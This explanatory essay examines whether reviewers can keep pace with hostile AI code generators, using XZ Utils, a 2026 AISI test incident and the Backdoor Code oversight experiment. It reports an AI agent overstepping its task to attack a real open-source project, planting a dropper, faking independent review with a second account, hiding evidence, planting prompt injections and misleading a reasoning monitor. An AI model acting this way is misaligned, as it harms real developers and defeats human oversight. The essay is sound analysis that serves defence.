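# Can human and AI reviewers keep pace with superintelligent code generators?

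## What the contest is and what would make it stable

In code review, someone other than the author examines a change to a program before anyone relies on it. Programmers adopted the practice mainly to catch honest mistakes. AI systems now write most of the new code at several leading laboratories, and other AI systems do a growing share of the checking. This makes more pressing an old worry in computer security that the author of the code may be hostile and much better at programming than any reviewer.

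A generator, the AI system that writes the code, submits a change. The reviewers, the people and AI systems that examine the code before use, accept or reject the change. If they accept a flawed change, the harm may come months later or never.

The hard case is a hostile generator that is also superintelligent, meaning far better than the best human experts at the task in question. No public system is that much better at every task, but on narrow tasks the gap can already be large. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Mythos Preview reached a speedup of about 52× in April 2026, while a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4×.

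For review, the distance between machine and human matters less than the capability gap, which is how much more capable the generator is than the strongest AI reviewer that people trust. People could close this gap immediately by letting the strongest model check its own work, but then they would be relying on a model they don't trust.

### How much code AI writes

Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's amended filing for its stock-market listing puts Claude's share of contributions above 90% for September 2026, according to a news flash from the Chinese financial outlet 金融界, *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in the spring that AI was writing roughly 80% of his company's code, according to The Next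 Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* (2026). At Google, AI generated 75% of new code in April, up from 50% the previous fall, and engineers still approved the changes, according to EconoTimes's *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

Elsewhere the share is probably lower. EconoTimes also cites a survey by the software company Sonar, whose 1,149 respondents estimated that AI generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. These shares depend on what one counts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier said that AI wrote 90% of the code there, but Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the company-wide average nearer 50% of merged lines and said the 90% figure was true only of a minority of teams.

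The reviewers' workload depends more on the amount of code than on the share. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and 金融界 puts the third-quarter figure at more than 45 times. Lines of code overstate productivity, as Anthropic warns, but a reviewer has to read them whether or not they were worth writing. At 45 times the 2024 volume, someone who spent an hour a day reading one colleague's changes would now need 45 hours a day at the same speed. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot check code as fast as Claude produces it.

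### How a change gets into a program

Programmers keep a project's code in a shared store that records every version. Someone who wants to change the code edits a separate copy and opens a pull request, a proposal that shows the lines to be added and removed. A person with authority over the project must approve the request before the change enters the shared version. In open-source software, where anyone may read the code and propose changes, programmers call that person a maintainer.

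In human code review, a colleague reads the changed lines, asks questions and requests corrections, often over several rounds. Most of the difficulty comes from code outside those lines. A line that looks harmless can be dangerous because of how a distant part of the program uses it, so a good reviewer has to know the rest of the program or read it.

Automated tests run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. They take few resources, so a project can run them on every change, but they cover only the inputs someone thought to try. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, about 3.4 × 10^38, and no test suite covers more than a tiny fraction of them.

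Static analysis examines code without running it. A tool might trace whether text that a stranger types into a web form can reach a database command unchecked. It can follow paths through the program that no test exercises. But it finds only the kinds of error that its makers described in advance, and it tends to give warnings about safe code.

Developers approve most of the code changes that AI coding assistants propose. The startup Modu collected more than 300,000 pull requests, and developers approved 74.3% of those from OpenAI's Codex and 73.7% of those from Anthropic's Claude Code, according to Palazzolo's *OpenAI Is Catching Up To Anthropic in AI Coding*. An approval rate depends on both the quality of the code and the patience of its reviewers, so it is weak evidence about either.

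Laboratories have now added AI reviewers to these older checks. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads each proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can merge, and OpenAI runs an automated reviewer on all its internal pull requests. The Claude Code team has described its process in the most detail. It combines automated verification, AI review and human approval that depends on the risk of the change, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026). In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Addy Osmani, Morgan Westlee Lunt and Qing Wang (2026) write that the aim is to spend as little human time on review as possible without increasing incidents or reverts (removals of changes that have already merged). InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one pull request went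 through more than fifty rounds of review overnight and that nobody on the team keeps a complete mental model of the codebase.

By the team's own measure, this works. *Comment l'équipe Claude Code revoit un code écrit à 90 % par Claude* (Human Coders News, 2026) reports that between June and September 2026 the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team reverted fell by over 40%. The team wants at most one person in the loop for each pull request. However, reverts and incidents reflect only the flaws that somebody noticed, and a working backdoor causes neither until someone uses it. These numbers are therefore almost no evidence about sabotage, though they are good evidence about accidents.

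### Accidents and backdoors

A vulnerability is a flaw in code that an attacker could exploit. Most are accidents. For example, a programmer forgets to check the length of an input, and an attacker later finds that an overly long input crashes the program or gives them control of it. A backdoor is a vulnerability or hidden behaviour that someone planted on purpose. An accidental vulnerability and a backdoor can consist of exactly the same code, so a reviewer may not be able to tell from the code alone whether the programmer forgot the length check or left it out deliberately.

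The difference between an accidental vulnerability and a backdoor still matters a good deal for review. Reviewers can learn from past mistakes where programmers tend to slip, but someone planting a backdoor can put it where reviewers seldom look. That person also knows about the flaw from the first day, while an accidental vulnerability may go unnoticed for years. And because a planted flaw can pass for a mistake, catching one does not automatically expose the culprit.

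### Measuring the reviewers

Two measures of reviewers' performance are recall, the share of real flaws they find, and precision, the share of their warnings that are correct. Suppose code contains 20 flaws and reviewers give 50 warnings, of which 15 are correct, each pointing to a different flaw. Their recall is 15/20, or 75%, and their precision is 15/50, or 30%.

Anthropic has published something close to a recall figure. The company examined the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and found that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught roughly a third of them before release. That is more impressive than it sounds, because these bugs had already slipped past very good engineers. But the figure covers only accidental bugs, and it doesn't measure how many false warnings came with the correct ones.

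Even very high recall can leave a defender exposed. Suppose reviewers have a 99% chance of catching each planted flaw, independently of the others, and a generator plants 100. The chance that they catch all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37%, which leaves about a 63% chance that at least one gets through. To have a 99% chance of catching all 100, the reviewers would need a recall of about 99.99%, which means missing about one flaw in 10,000 instead of one in 100.

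That calculation assumes the generator is allowed to keep trying after it is caught. If people could prove that the first flaw they caught was deliberate, and then withdrew the generator from use, a backdoor would get through only if the first attempt succeeded. That would cut the risk from 63% to 1% with the same recall. Much therefore depends on whether a planted flaw can pass for a mistake.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Reviewers might catch every flaw of most kinds but miss one rare kind every time, and their recall on a mixed test set could still be 99%. A generator that discovered the rare kind could get all 100 of its flaws through, and the test score would not have revealed this risk.

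The second calculation concerns precision, the share of alarms that are real. Suppose that 10 changes in a million are hostile and that 1% of harmless changes raise an alarm. A million changes then produce about 10,000 false alarms and at most 10 real ones, so precision is at most about 0.1%. If a person needs fifteen minutes to settle each alarm (a guess, and perhaps a generous one), settling them all takes about 2,500 hours, more than a working year. The false-alarm rate would have to drop from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 100,000 just for false alarms to equal real ones.

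Reviewers can usually raise their recall by giving warnings more readily, but this also produces more false alarms. People who see a thousand false alarms for every real one will eventually start dismissing warnings without checking them.

### What would count as stable

We can call the contest stable if the chance that a serious planted flaw gets through stays low as both sides improve, and the burden of review stays bearable. The second condition is needed because a project could always make itself safe by accepting almost no code or spending years on each change. The volume of code also matters. If a laboratory merges 45 times as much code and the hostile share stays the same, its reviewers must miss flaws at one forty-fifth of the old rate to let through the same number as before.

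The contest could go three ways. First, the reviewers may keep up, improving as the generators do, so that few planted flaws get through. Second, the lead may alternate, with each new generator ahead for some months until the reviewers get stronger models or better tools. The damage then depends on how long each generator's lead lasts and on whether anybody rechecks the code accepted during that time, because a backdoor that got in will still be there after the reviewers catch up. Third, the reviewers may fall behind permanently, so that no affordable amount of checking brings the miss rate back down. Only the first outcome is stable by the definition above. A few months of good results would fit the early stage of any of the three, and which one to expect depends on which side gains an advantage as both improve.

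It also depends on how far a weaker system can oversee a stronger one, and the evidence on that is thin. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which teams of Claude agents worked on supervising a strong model with a weak one. Success was measured as the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours. Anthropic says the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The experiment also tested how much a strong model can learn from a weak teacher, which is probably an easier problem than catching a strong model that is hiding something.

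Six asymmetries between the generator and the reviewers bear on the outcome, and their weight varies from case to case:

- A generator may need only one backdoor to get through, while the reviewers have to catch them all.
- The side that moves last can respond to what the other has done, which favours a generator that knows the reviewers' methods in advance and favours reviewers who can return to old code with newer tools.
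- Reviewers with the full source code, its history and a safe place to run it can check far more than reviewers who see only a finished program.
- If an attempt costs the generator a few cents and a proper check costs an hour of somebody's time, the generator can win by volume.
- Reviewers that come from the same model family as the generator, as when Claude reviews what Claude wrote, may share its blind spots, and then adding more of them helps little.
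- A generator that loses its position after one proven backdoor has to be much more careful than one that can simply try again.

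## Two attempts to get malicious code past open-source maintainers

Open-source projects are an obvious place to plant a backdoor because anyone may propose a change, many maintainers are volunteers with little spare time, and one small component can end up inside thousands of other programs. Corrupting a component to harm the users of software that depends on it is called a supply-chain attack. The best-documented attempt by people was on XZ Utils, discovered in March 2024. In July 2026, an AI agent made a much cruder attempt on another project during a British government test. Both attempts failed, and each time the person who raised the alarm had no role in the project.

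### XZ Utils, 2021 to 2024

XZ Utils is a set of data compression tools included in almost every version of Linux. In 2021, an unpaid programmer named Lasse Collin was maintaining it almost alone. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), by the programmer Russ Cox, uses public emails and code changes to reconstruct what happened next.

An account named "Jia Tan" sent its first patch, a small and harmless one, in October 2021, and went on to send other useful changes. In the spring of 2022, two accounts with no history in the project began complaining on its mailing list that patches were waiting too long, and pressed Collin to bring in another maintainer. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems, that XZ Utils was an unpaid hobby project and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. By the end of June he was describing Jia Tan as practically a co-maintainer. Jia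 Tan was merging changes directly by the end of that year and published a first release in March 2023.

The complaining accounts left almost no other trace online. Many people who have studied the case suspect that the accounts belonged to the same operation, but nobody has proved this or publicly identified the person or group behind Jia Tan.

The backdoor went out in XZ Utils 5.6.0 on 24 February 2024 and again in 5.6.1 on 9 March. It targeted OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to remote machines. Several Linux distributions had modified OpenSSH in a way that indirectly loaded the XZ library, which it does not otherwise use. On those systems, anyone with a particular secret key could run commands without logging in. Someone reviewing OpenSSH would have had little reason to read the code of a compression tool.

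Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor by accident while timing small changes to the database on a machine running a development version of Debian. He was trying to minimize other activity on the machine when he noticed that the login process was using a surprising amount of processor time, even for login attempts that failed at once. Logins took about 0.8 seconds instead of about 0.3. Freund traced the extra time to the XZ library, and remembered an odd memory warning he had seen in automated tests some weeks earlier. He first assumed that someone had tampered with Debian's copy, but then found that the problem came from XZ Utils itself. He published his findings on a security mailing list on 29 March.

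By then the two bad versions had been out for up to 34 days. They had reached the development or testing editions of Debian, Fedora, openSUSE and Kali Linux, but not the stable editions that run most servers. They came close to reaching a stable edition, though. The day before Freund's message, Jia Tan had asked Ubuntu to adopt version 5.6.1, and Ubuntu's next long-term edition was due in April.

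Ordinary review failed here mainly because the attacker had become the reviewer. The project had two active maintainers, so there was no third person to check what one of them merged, and Collin had good reason to trust someone who had done useful work for two years. The distributions that packaged XZ Utils relied on the project's own review because they cannot reread every line of the thousands of programs they ship.

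Even a careful outsider would have struggled to find the backdoor. Jia Tan had put the malicious parts in material that people seldom read as code, and the packages sent to users differed from the source in the public repository, so someone who read all the ordinary source code would still have missed part of the attack. The project's tests passed because the backdoor did nothing visible under most conditions. The one real warning was the memory errors that Freund later remembered, which other developers had also noticed. Jia Tan worked with those developers on the errors and offered an innocent explanation, and version 5.6.1 was partly an attempt to eliminate the errors.

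### Mythos 5 and a stranger's project, July 2026

The second attempt began with a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates the most capable AI models. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for an AI agent to break into. The agent's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data, the "flag". According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran the exercise 122 times on seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet between 25 and 28 July.

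AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5, a restricted model for security work, took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in one of its 35 runs. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) gives two reasons for caution in comparing the models: most of the actions came from one long effort by a single agent, and AISI had not established that it tested both models under matching conditions.

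That agent had decided it could reach the flag through a real open-source project called myNetwork, whose name matched a keyword from the exercise. It then found a developer whose email domain matched an entry in the test network's records, and inferred that a machine in the test would automatically download this developer's software. The inference was wrong, and neither the developer nor the project was connected to AISI. If the attack had succeeded, it would have infected the computers of people who worked on the project or downloaded its software, and the agent still would not have reached the flag.

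The agent opened a pull request that looked like an ordinary fix but contained a dropper, a program that installs other malicious software. Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, read the change and publicly warned the maintainer that it contained malware. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* relays his account from a Reuters interview.

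The agent denied the charge, altered the code to remove the evidence and kept insisting that the maintainer merge it. At one point it claimed that the malicious code was accidentally left over from private testing. It then used a second account to pose as a user of the software who had reviewed the change and found nothing wrong, and replied from the first account to thank this user for the independent verification. The model's summarised reasoning, in the part of AISI's technical report that Willison (2026) reproduces, shows that it meant the second account's comment to look like independent feedback.

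Demir did not know he was arguing with an AI, and he began to doubt his own reading when two accounts disagreed with him. So he ran the code in a sandbox, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer, and asked Claude to help evaluate it. Both checks supported his first conclusion. The agent briefly had access to the sandbox during the test, so the isolation probably spared him some damage. While investigating, Demir also found that the agent had planted hidden instructions for the developer's AI coding assistant in a bug report on another of the developer's projects.

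The maintainer confirmed that the pull request contained a dropper and closed it for security reasons. The agent had also been sending emails to the maintainer and another developer, some with malicious downloads. One aim was to obtain credentials that would have let the agent merge the request itself. A reviewer who rejected the code could still have let it in by opening the wrong attachment.

### What AISI noticed, and when

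The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and AISI learned of it on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team started reading the agent's activity within minutes and quickly found the pull request. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run of the evaluation and isolated the machines involved.

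An hour is a fast response, but the alert came late. It came from general monitoring for unusual network traffic, and AISI had no live monitoring of the evaluation that could have blocked the first malicious step. The agent's choice to use Tor triggered the alert, so an agent that caused the same trouble over an ordinary connection might have gone on longer before anyone at AISI looked.

AISI judged that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. Human vigilance stopped the attack on myNetwork, and no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent. The institute has since started building real-time monitoring and tighter network controls. In its October account, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. The same principle would apply to code review, which would have to work even when the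 code's author is hostile.

### How far the test conditions explain it

AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests and actions. It does this to measure a model's full capabilities, and the public does not get models in this state. The agents did not escape from their sandbox or try to. Willison, a programmer who writes widely about language models, was not at all surprised that agents in this set-up attacked real targets.

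AISI had also given some agents working on the harder range the instructions for the easier one. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, relays Anthropic's explanation that the wrong instructions prohibited the intended route, making the task very difficult or impossible to solve within the rules. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

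These conditions explain much of what happened, but not all of it. AISI reports that in some runs, agents took unsanctioned actions even though they had the instructions needed to solve the task as intended. Nobody asked for deception in any run. The agent deceived people to finish a task, so reviewers can face a hostile author even when nobody involved wants to harm them.

The test conditions matter less for whether reviewers can keep pace than for judging Mythos 5, because the hard case already assumes a hostile generator. The useful part of the incident here is what happened after the pull request arrived, when the maintainer and Demir did not know that a test was under way.

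### Did the model know that its targets were real?

In August AISI called the evidence mixed on whether the agent thought it was acting in the real world. In its reasoning, the agent sometimes treated the setting as real and sometimes as part of the exercise. It called the people it was attacking "personas". If it believed they were characters in a simulation, the episode would be closer to a misunderstanding than to an attack.

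AISI's follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), makes the innocent explanation harder to accept. On long tasks, the software around a model periodically condenses earlier work into a summary, and the model continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious change and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no link to the test, and that the model was on the real internet. They then let Mythos 5 continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying the responses so that nothing could reach the outside world. In separate runs, they asked the model about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

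After about four edits, Mythos 5 wrote more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but even with 16 edits it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, it continued in 3 of 25 samples. They note that such an instruction would usually appear in the prompt, where it might carry more weight than in a summary.

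Mythos 5's arguments that the maintainer was simulated were often bad. For example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but plenty of human programmers keep such a file because they use an AI assistant. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they found supported the conclusion that let the attack continue. They call this motivated reasoning, which is probably the best description of the pattern, although it doesn't settle what, if anything, the model believed at the time.

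Other models did similar things to a lesser extent. Six of the seven models in the replays frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, but its reasoning showed more signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, which the researchers think may explain part of the improvement.

Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day in October. The company described the episode as a serious failure of alignment and, as Constantin reports, found that its newer models began the same attack far less often in replays. By contrast, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made such attacks more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

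AISI and Anthropic shared the unredacted transcripts and discussed their findings as they went. Because AISI ran the test and Anthropic built the model, a review by someone with no stake in the results would be valuable. AISI arranged to give the transcripts to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and investigates incidents, but METR had not yet reviewed them when AISI published its October findings.

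A reviewer learns little by asking the generator whether its change is harmful, since Mythos 5 could answer correctly and attack anyway. An AI reviewer that reads the generator's reasoning may also be misled by it. In a separate incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store from which most Python software is installed. When Anthropic later tested several kinds of monitor on the record of that incident, one that read the model's reasoning missed the attack, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated and the harm unreal. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught this sort of behaviour.

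### Patience, cost, pressure and luck

Jia Tan spent 28 months on useful work before releasing the backdoor in XZ Utils, roughly 590 times as long as the agent's effort against myNetwork, which lasted about 34.5 hours. That ratio overstates the difference in labour, since Jia Tan presumably did not work around the clock. It also compares a very good attack with a poor one. The agent asked strangers to trust an account with no record and argued when Demir caught it.

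A person like Jia Tan can work on only so many projects at once. Spending two years on one leaves less time for others, and a single discovery can waste all that work. AISI has not published what its runs cost, but it ran the exercise 122 times as a routine evaluation, which suggests that one more attempt is cheap. Someone with many agents could in principle have each of them build a good record at a different project. No such campaign has come to light. If one did, maintainers could no longer treat two years of helpful contributions as strong evidence of good faith, because that record would have become easy to produce.

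The effort required of defenders did not fall in the same way. To deal with one agent's attempt, a maintainer and a student had to read the code, set up a sandbox and argue with two accounts. The agent replaced its malicious code twice after objections, and each new version needed another review. Being caught was also only a small setback for the agent. GitHub suspended one of its accounts, but the agent appealed and used others.

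Both campaigns used false identities to press people for approval, but the results differed. The messages to Collin were about his duty to users and his lack of time. He was already tired, and no test could have told him whether he was letting people down. He gave up some of his control to someone who seemed to be offering help. The pressure on Demir was about whether the code was malicious, which he could settle by running it. This suggests that reviewers withstand pressure better when they can test what they are being told. They have no such test when deciding whom to trust with approval rights, and an attacker who gains those rights no longer has to argue for any particular change.

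AI reviewers would help with some of this. They do not get exhausted or feel guilty about a backlog, and Claude's opinion helped Demir hold out against two hostile accounts. The Claude model he asked may well have been from the same family as the one he was arguing with, but any shared blind spots did not matter in this case. However, AI reviewers can treat text in the material they examine as an instruction, and the agent tried to exploit this weakness with its hidden message to the developer's assistant.

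The defenders of XZ Utils depended more on luck than those of myNetwork did. Freund said that his discovery had needed a lot of coincidences. He happened to be running a development system, he was timing something so small that half a second mattered, and he remembered an old warning. With so many people using Linux, somebody would probably have noticed the slow logins eventually, but perhaps only after the backdoor had reached millions of servers and its owner had begun to use it. The slowdown was also a defect in the attack, and a better programmer might have avoided it, so that Freund would not have noticed anything.

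Demir's catch owed less to chance, because he read the proposed change and recognised what it did, as a reviewer should. But nobody had assigned him to read it, so it was still lucky that he did. It is impossible to know whether the maintainer would have caught the dropper alone. Models of the Mythos family are already very good at finding bugs in other people's code, but a generator with a larger lead over its reviewers would presumably write changes whose purpose a student could not recognise by reading them.

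### The attempts that nobody noticed

Defenders caught both of these attempts, but a supply-chain attack enters the public record only when somebody discovers it. If defenders catch a share *r* of all attempts, they miss an average of (1 − *r*)/*r* for every one they catch. That is one missed attempt for every nine caught if *r* is 90%, one for each one caught if *r* is 50%, and 19 for each one caught if *r* is 5%. The two catches are compatible with all three rates, so they can't be used to estimate *r*.

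The attempts that people catch are also a biased sample. They tend to be those that slowed a machine down, pressed maintainers too hard or targeted a project where someone was paying attention. Lessons from them about how attackers behave may apply mainly to attackers who make mistakes.

Related incidents suggest that the public record of such attempts is incomplete. After Freund's discovery, programmers reviewed Jia Tan's other contributions and found a 2021 change to another project, libarchive, that replaced a safer way of printing text with a less safe one. The maintainers had merged it with little discussion, and it stayed in place for more than two years. They reversed it in 2024, but it is still unclear whether the change was a planted flaw, a rehearsal or an honest mistake. In April 2024 two open-source foundations, OpenSSF and OpenJS, warned that unknown people had asked for maintainer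 status at JavaScript projects in a similar way, and that the projects had refused.

The PyPI incident is more troubling because that attack succeeded. Nobody has to approve a new package before it appears on PyPI. Anthropic found that 15 systems installed the package Mythos 5 uploaded, and that the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a real security company's database. Anthropic discovered this by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. The search missed a set of transcripts that showed another break-in, carried out in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic did not find until August. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

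A laboratory has a record of everything its agents did, including the attempts that worked, so in principle it can count them all. AISI could examine all 122 of its runs this way, and it has since searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. An open-source maintainer sees only the pull request. If the project has accepted a well-made backdoor, its records show an ordinary approved change, indistinguishable from the legitimate ones around it. To measure what share of planted flaws reviewers catch, someone has to plant them on purpose and keep a list of where they are.

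## The Backdoor Code game: planting and finding flaws as models improve

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment of this kind in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, in which some AI models planted flaws and others looked for them. They tried every pairing of attacker and guard among 14 models of very different ability to see how each side's results changed as the models improved. The game was one of four they used to study how well a weaker AI system can supervise a stronger one, a problem researchers call scalable oversight.

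### The rules

The attacker receives a programming problem and a correct solution, which is a short program in Python. The researchers took 225 competition-level problems from a public collection called APPS. The attacker changes the program to add a backdoor and names an input that should trigger it. It wins if three conditions hold:

- The changed program still passes the problem's original tests, which the attacker cannot see.
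- The program gives a wrong answer on the input the attacker named.
- The guard does not flag the program as suspicious or malicious.

The attacker has up to five tries at meeting the first two conditions and loses if every try fails. The researchers pass only working backdoors to the guard, after removing all comments from the code. The guard gives five independent verdicts, and the majority decides.

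A guard can win without doing anything, because some attackers never produce a working backdoor. The game also doesn't penalize false alarms, since the guard sees only programs that contain a backdoor. A guard that flagged everything would win every game but be useless to a maintainer. The game therefore measures something close to recall and does not measure precision.

### From win rates to ratings

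The researchers converted the win rates into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. Each model has one rating as a guard, E_G, and another as an attacker, E_H. The guard's chance of winning depends only on the difference between them:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

With equal ratings, the guard wins half the time. A guard 200 points behind wins about 24% of games. At 400 points behind, the exponent is 1, so the guard wins 1/11 of games, or about 9%.

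To measure general ability, the researchers used a separate set of Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The models' ratings ranged from 1103, for a small Llama model, to 1377, for a version of GPT-4o from early 2025. These ratings are a rough measure of ability, because people may vote for an answer they like over one from a more capable model.

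A 400-point gap in general ability need not mean a 400-point gap in the game. Engels and colleagues link the two with a line that has a plateau at each end. Below some level of general ability, g₁, a model cannot play at all, much as a toddler loses every game of chess. Above a higher level, g₂, there is nothing left to gain, as with two perfect players of tic-tac-toe. Between these levels, skill rises in a straight line:

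E(g) = E₁ + α(g − g₁)

Here E₁ is the rating on the lower plateau, and the slope α is the number of game points that each point of general ability adds. If α is 0.5, 100 more points of general ability add 50 points in the game.

The researchers first tried this on a simple counting game, in which players take turns raising a count by one to four, and whoever says "21" wins. Both plateaus appeared, because weak models could not play properly and strong ones had found the perfect strategy. In the oversight games, the researchers added a plateau only where it improved the fit enough to justify the extra parameter.

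### Attackers gained faster, but their backdoors were no subtler

Guards started well ahead in Backdoor Code. Even the strongest attackers did not win significantly more than half their games against the weakest guards. But attackers improved steeply as models became more capable, while guards' performance stayed nearly flat. The blog post *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* warned that a future model could be better at planting backdoors than at finding them.

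The stronger models won more often because more of their backdoors worked. When the researchers looked only at the backdoors that worked, they found that those written by stronger models were no more likely to get past a guard, so the extra wins don't necessarily mean that reviewers will fall behind permanently.

This matters because the attacker's chance of winning is the probability that it writes a working backdoor multiplied by the probability that a working backdoor gets past the guard. Suppose the second probability is 50% for every attacker. A weak attacker that writes a working backdoor for 20% of the programs wins 10% of its games, and a strong one that does so for 90% of them wins 45%. The strong attacker's rating is about 350 points higher, although its backdoors are just as easy to spot. If its backdoors always worked, it would still win only 50% of its games, which would raise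 its rating by only another 35 points.

So the steep slope mostly reflects models learning to write code that passes hidden tests. It should flatten once nearly every attempt works, unless the backdoors also become harder to spot. The scoring probably also makes the guards' line look flatter, because a guard's skill doesn't matter in games the attacker loses on its own.

A superintelligent generator would presumably plant a working backdoor almost every time, so the outcome would depend on whether reviewers notice it. The game showed no trend in how often reviewers notice working backdoors, which is more encouraging for them than the slopes suggest. This evidence is weak, though, because a poor attacker's working backdoors probably come from the programs where planting one is easiest, while a good attacker's come from a wider range. Comparing the two mixes the effect of the attacker with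 that of the program, which could hide a real change in subtlety.

### Letting each model vet the next

To supervise a model far more capable than the one they trust, people could have the trusted model vet a slightly stronger one, then use that one to vet the next, and so on until they reach the target. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

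Each added step narrows the gaps but creates another opportunity to fail. Suppose the target is 500 general points above the first guard, each general point is worth one game point to both sides, and guards have a 200-point advantage over attackers of equal ability. With one step, the attacker is 300 game points ahead and the guard succeeds about 15% of the time. With two steps, each attacker is 50 points ahead, so each guard succeeds about 43% of the time and both succeed about 18% of the time. With three, each guard succeeds about 55% of the time, but all three succeed only about 16% of the time.

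The intermediate steps help here because guards have an advantage at equal ability. If attackers have the advantage instead, a single step is usually best. In Backdoor Code, the fitted lines imply that two steps are best over a limited range of gaps, but that a single step is best when the target is very strong, because attackers gain much faster than guards.

The researchers estimated the chance of success with the best number of steps for a target 400 general points above the first guard. It was 10.0% for Backdoor Code, 51.7% for Debate, in which a judge decides between two models arguing for opposite answers, and 13.5% and 9.4% for the other two games. Outside Debate, the estimates fall to almost zero at a gap of around 1,000 points.

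Debate's 51.7% is hardly better than guessing, even though it is five times the figure for Backdoor Code, because a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. More encouragingly, Debate judges improved with general ability on most of the question sets, while debaters did not get better at misleading them.

The 10.0% estimate for Backdoor Code is shaky for a different reason. The most and least capable models in the experiment were only 274 points apart, so the researchers extrapolated to a gap of 400 by extending straight lines with no upper plateau. The estimate also fits badly with their finding about subtlety. If the guard wins at most 10% of games, at least 90% of working backdoors must get past it. Yet the researchers describe one backdoor as highly successful because only three of 14 guards, or 21%, identified it. If backdoors remained as easy to spot as they were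 in the experiment, the guard's success rate would probably level off well above 10%. For it to fall to 10%, attackers would have to get better at hiding backdoors, which may well happen but did not in this experiment.

### Taking the same risk again and again

Even a good chance of success may not be enough if people have to rely on it repeatedly. Engels and colleagues give a formula for how long safety lasts when a single failure is permanent. If the chance of failure is *p* in each period of length τ, the probability of having had no failure by time *t* is (1 − *p*)^(*t*/τ). This drops to one half at

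t½ = τ × ln(1/2) / ln(1 − p)

With a 1% chance of failure each month, the half-life is 0.693/0.01005, or about 69 months. With a 10% chance, it is 0.693/0.105, or about 6.6 months. For small risks, dividing 0.69 by the monthly risk *p* gives nearly the same answer, so halving the risk roughly doubles the half-life.

For code review, it may be more natural to measure risk per change than per month. Suppose each change has a one-in-a-million chance of introducing a serious backdoor and a laboratory merges 10,000 changes a month. The monthly risk is about 1%, and the half-life is about 69 months. If the laboratory merges eight times as many changes and its reviewers are no better, the half-life falls to less than nine months.

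The formula assumes that the risk stays constant and that one failure does not make another more likely. A generator that improves every few months breaks the first assumption. The formula also treats every failure as final, which is too pessimistic for a backdoor that somebody finds and removes before anyone uses it.

### How closely the game resembles code review

Each program in the game was short and self-contained. The researchers acknowledge that the backdoors were simpler than real exploits and often obvious to humans, and that a real attack may span several files, as the XZ Utils backdoor did. A backdoor may be harder to hide in a short exercise than in a large project, so the game could underestimate what a capable attacker can do. Reviewing a real pull request, such as those OpenAI's automated code reviewer reads, also depends on the surrounding code.

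The attackers were ordinary models that had been prompted, but not trained, to plant backdoors. The researchers could not have trained many of them, because the companies that own them do not release them for retraining. An attacker that practised against a particular guard might learn what it misses. The guards had no special training either, and they could only read the code, whereas Demir had been able to run it.

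The models also date from early 2025, and the strongest was well behind the systems that now write most of the code at the leading laboratories. Newer models may have become subtler, even though subtlety did not improve across the models in the game.

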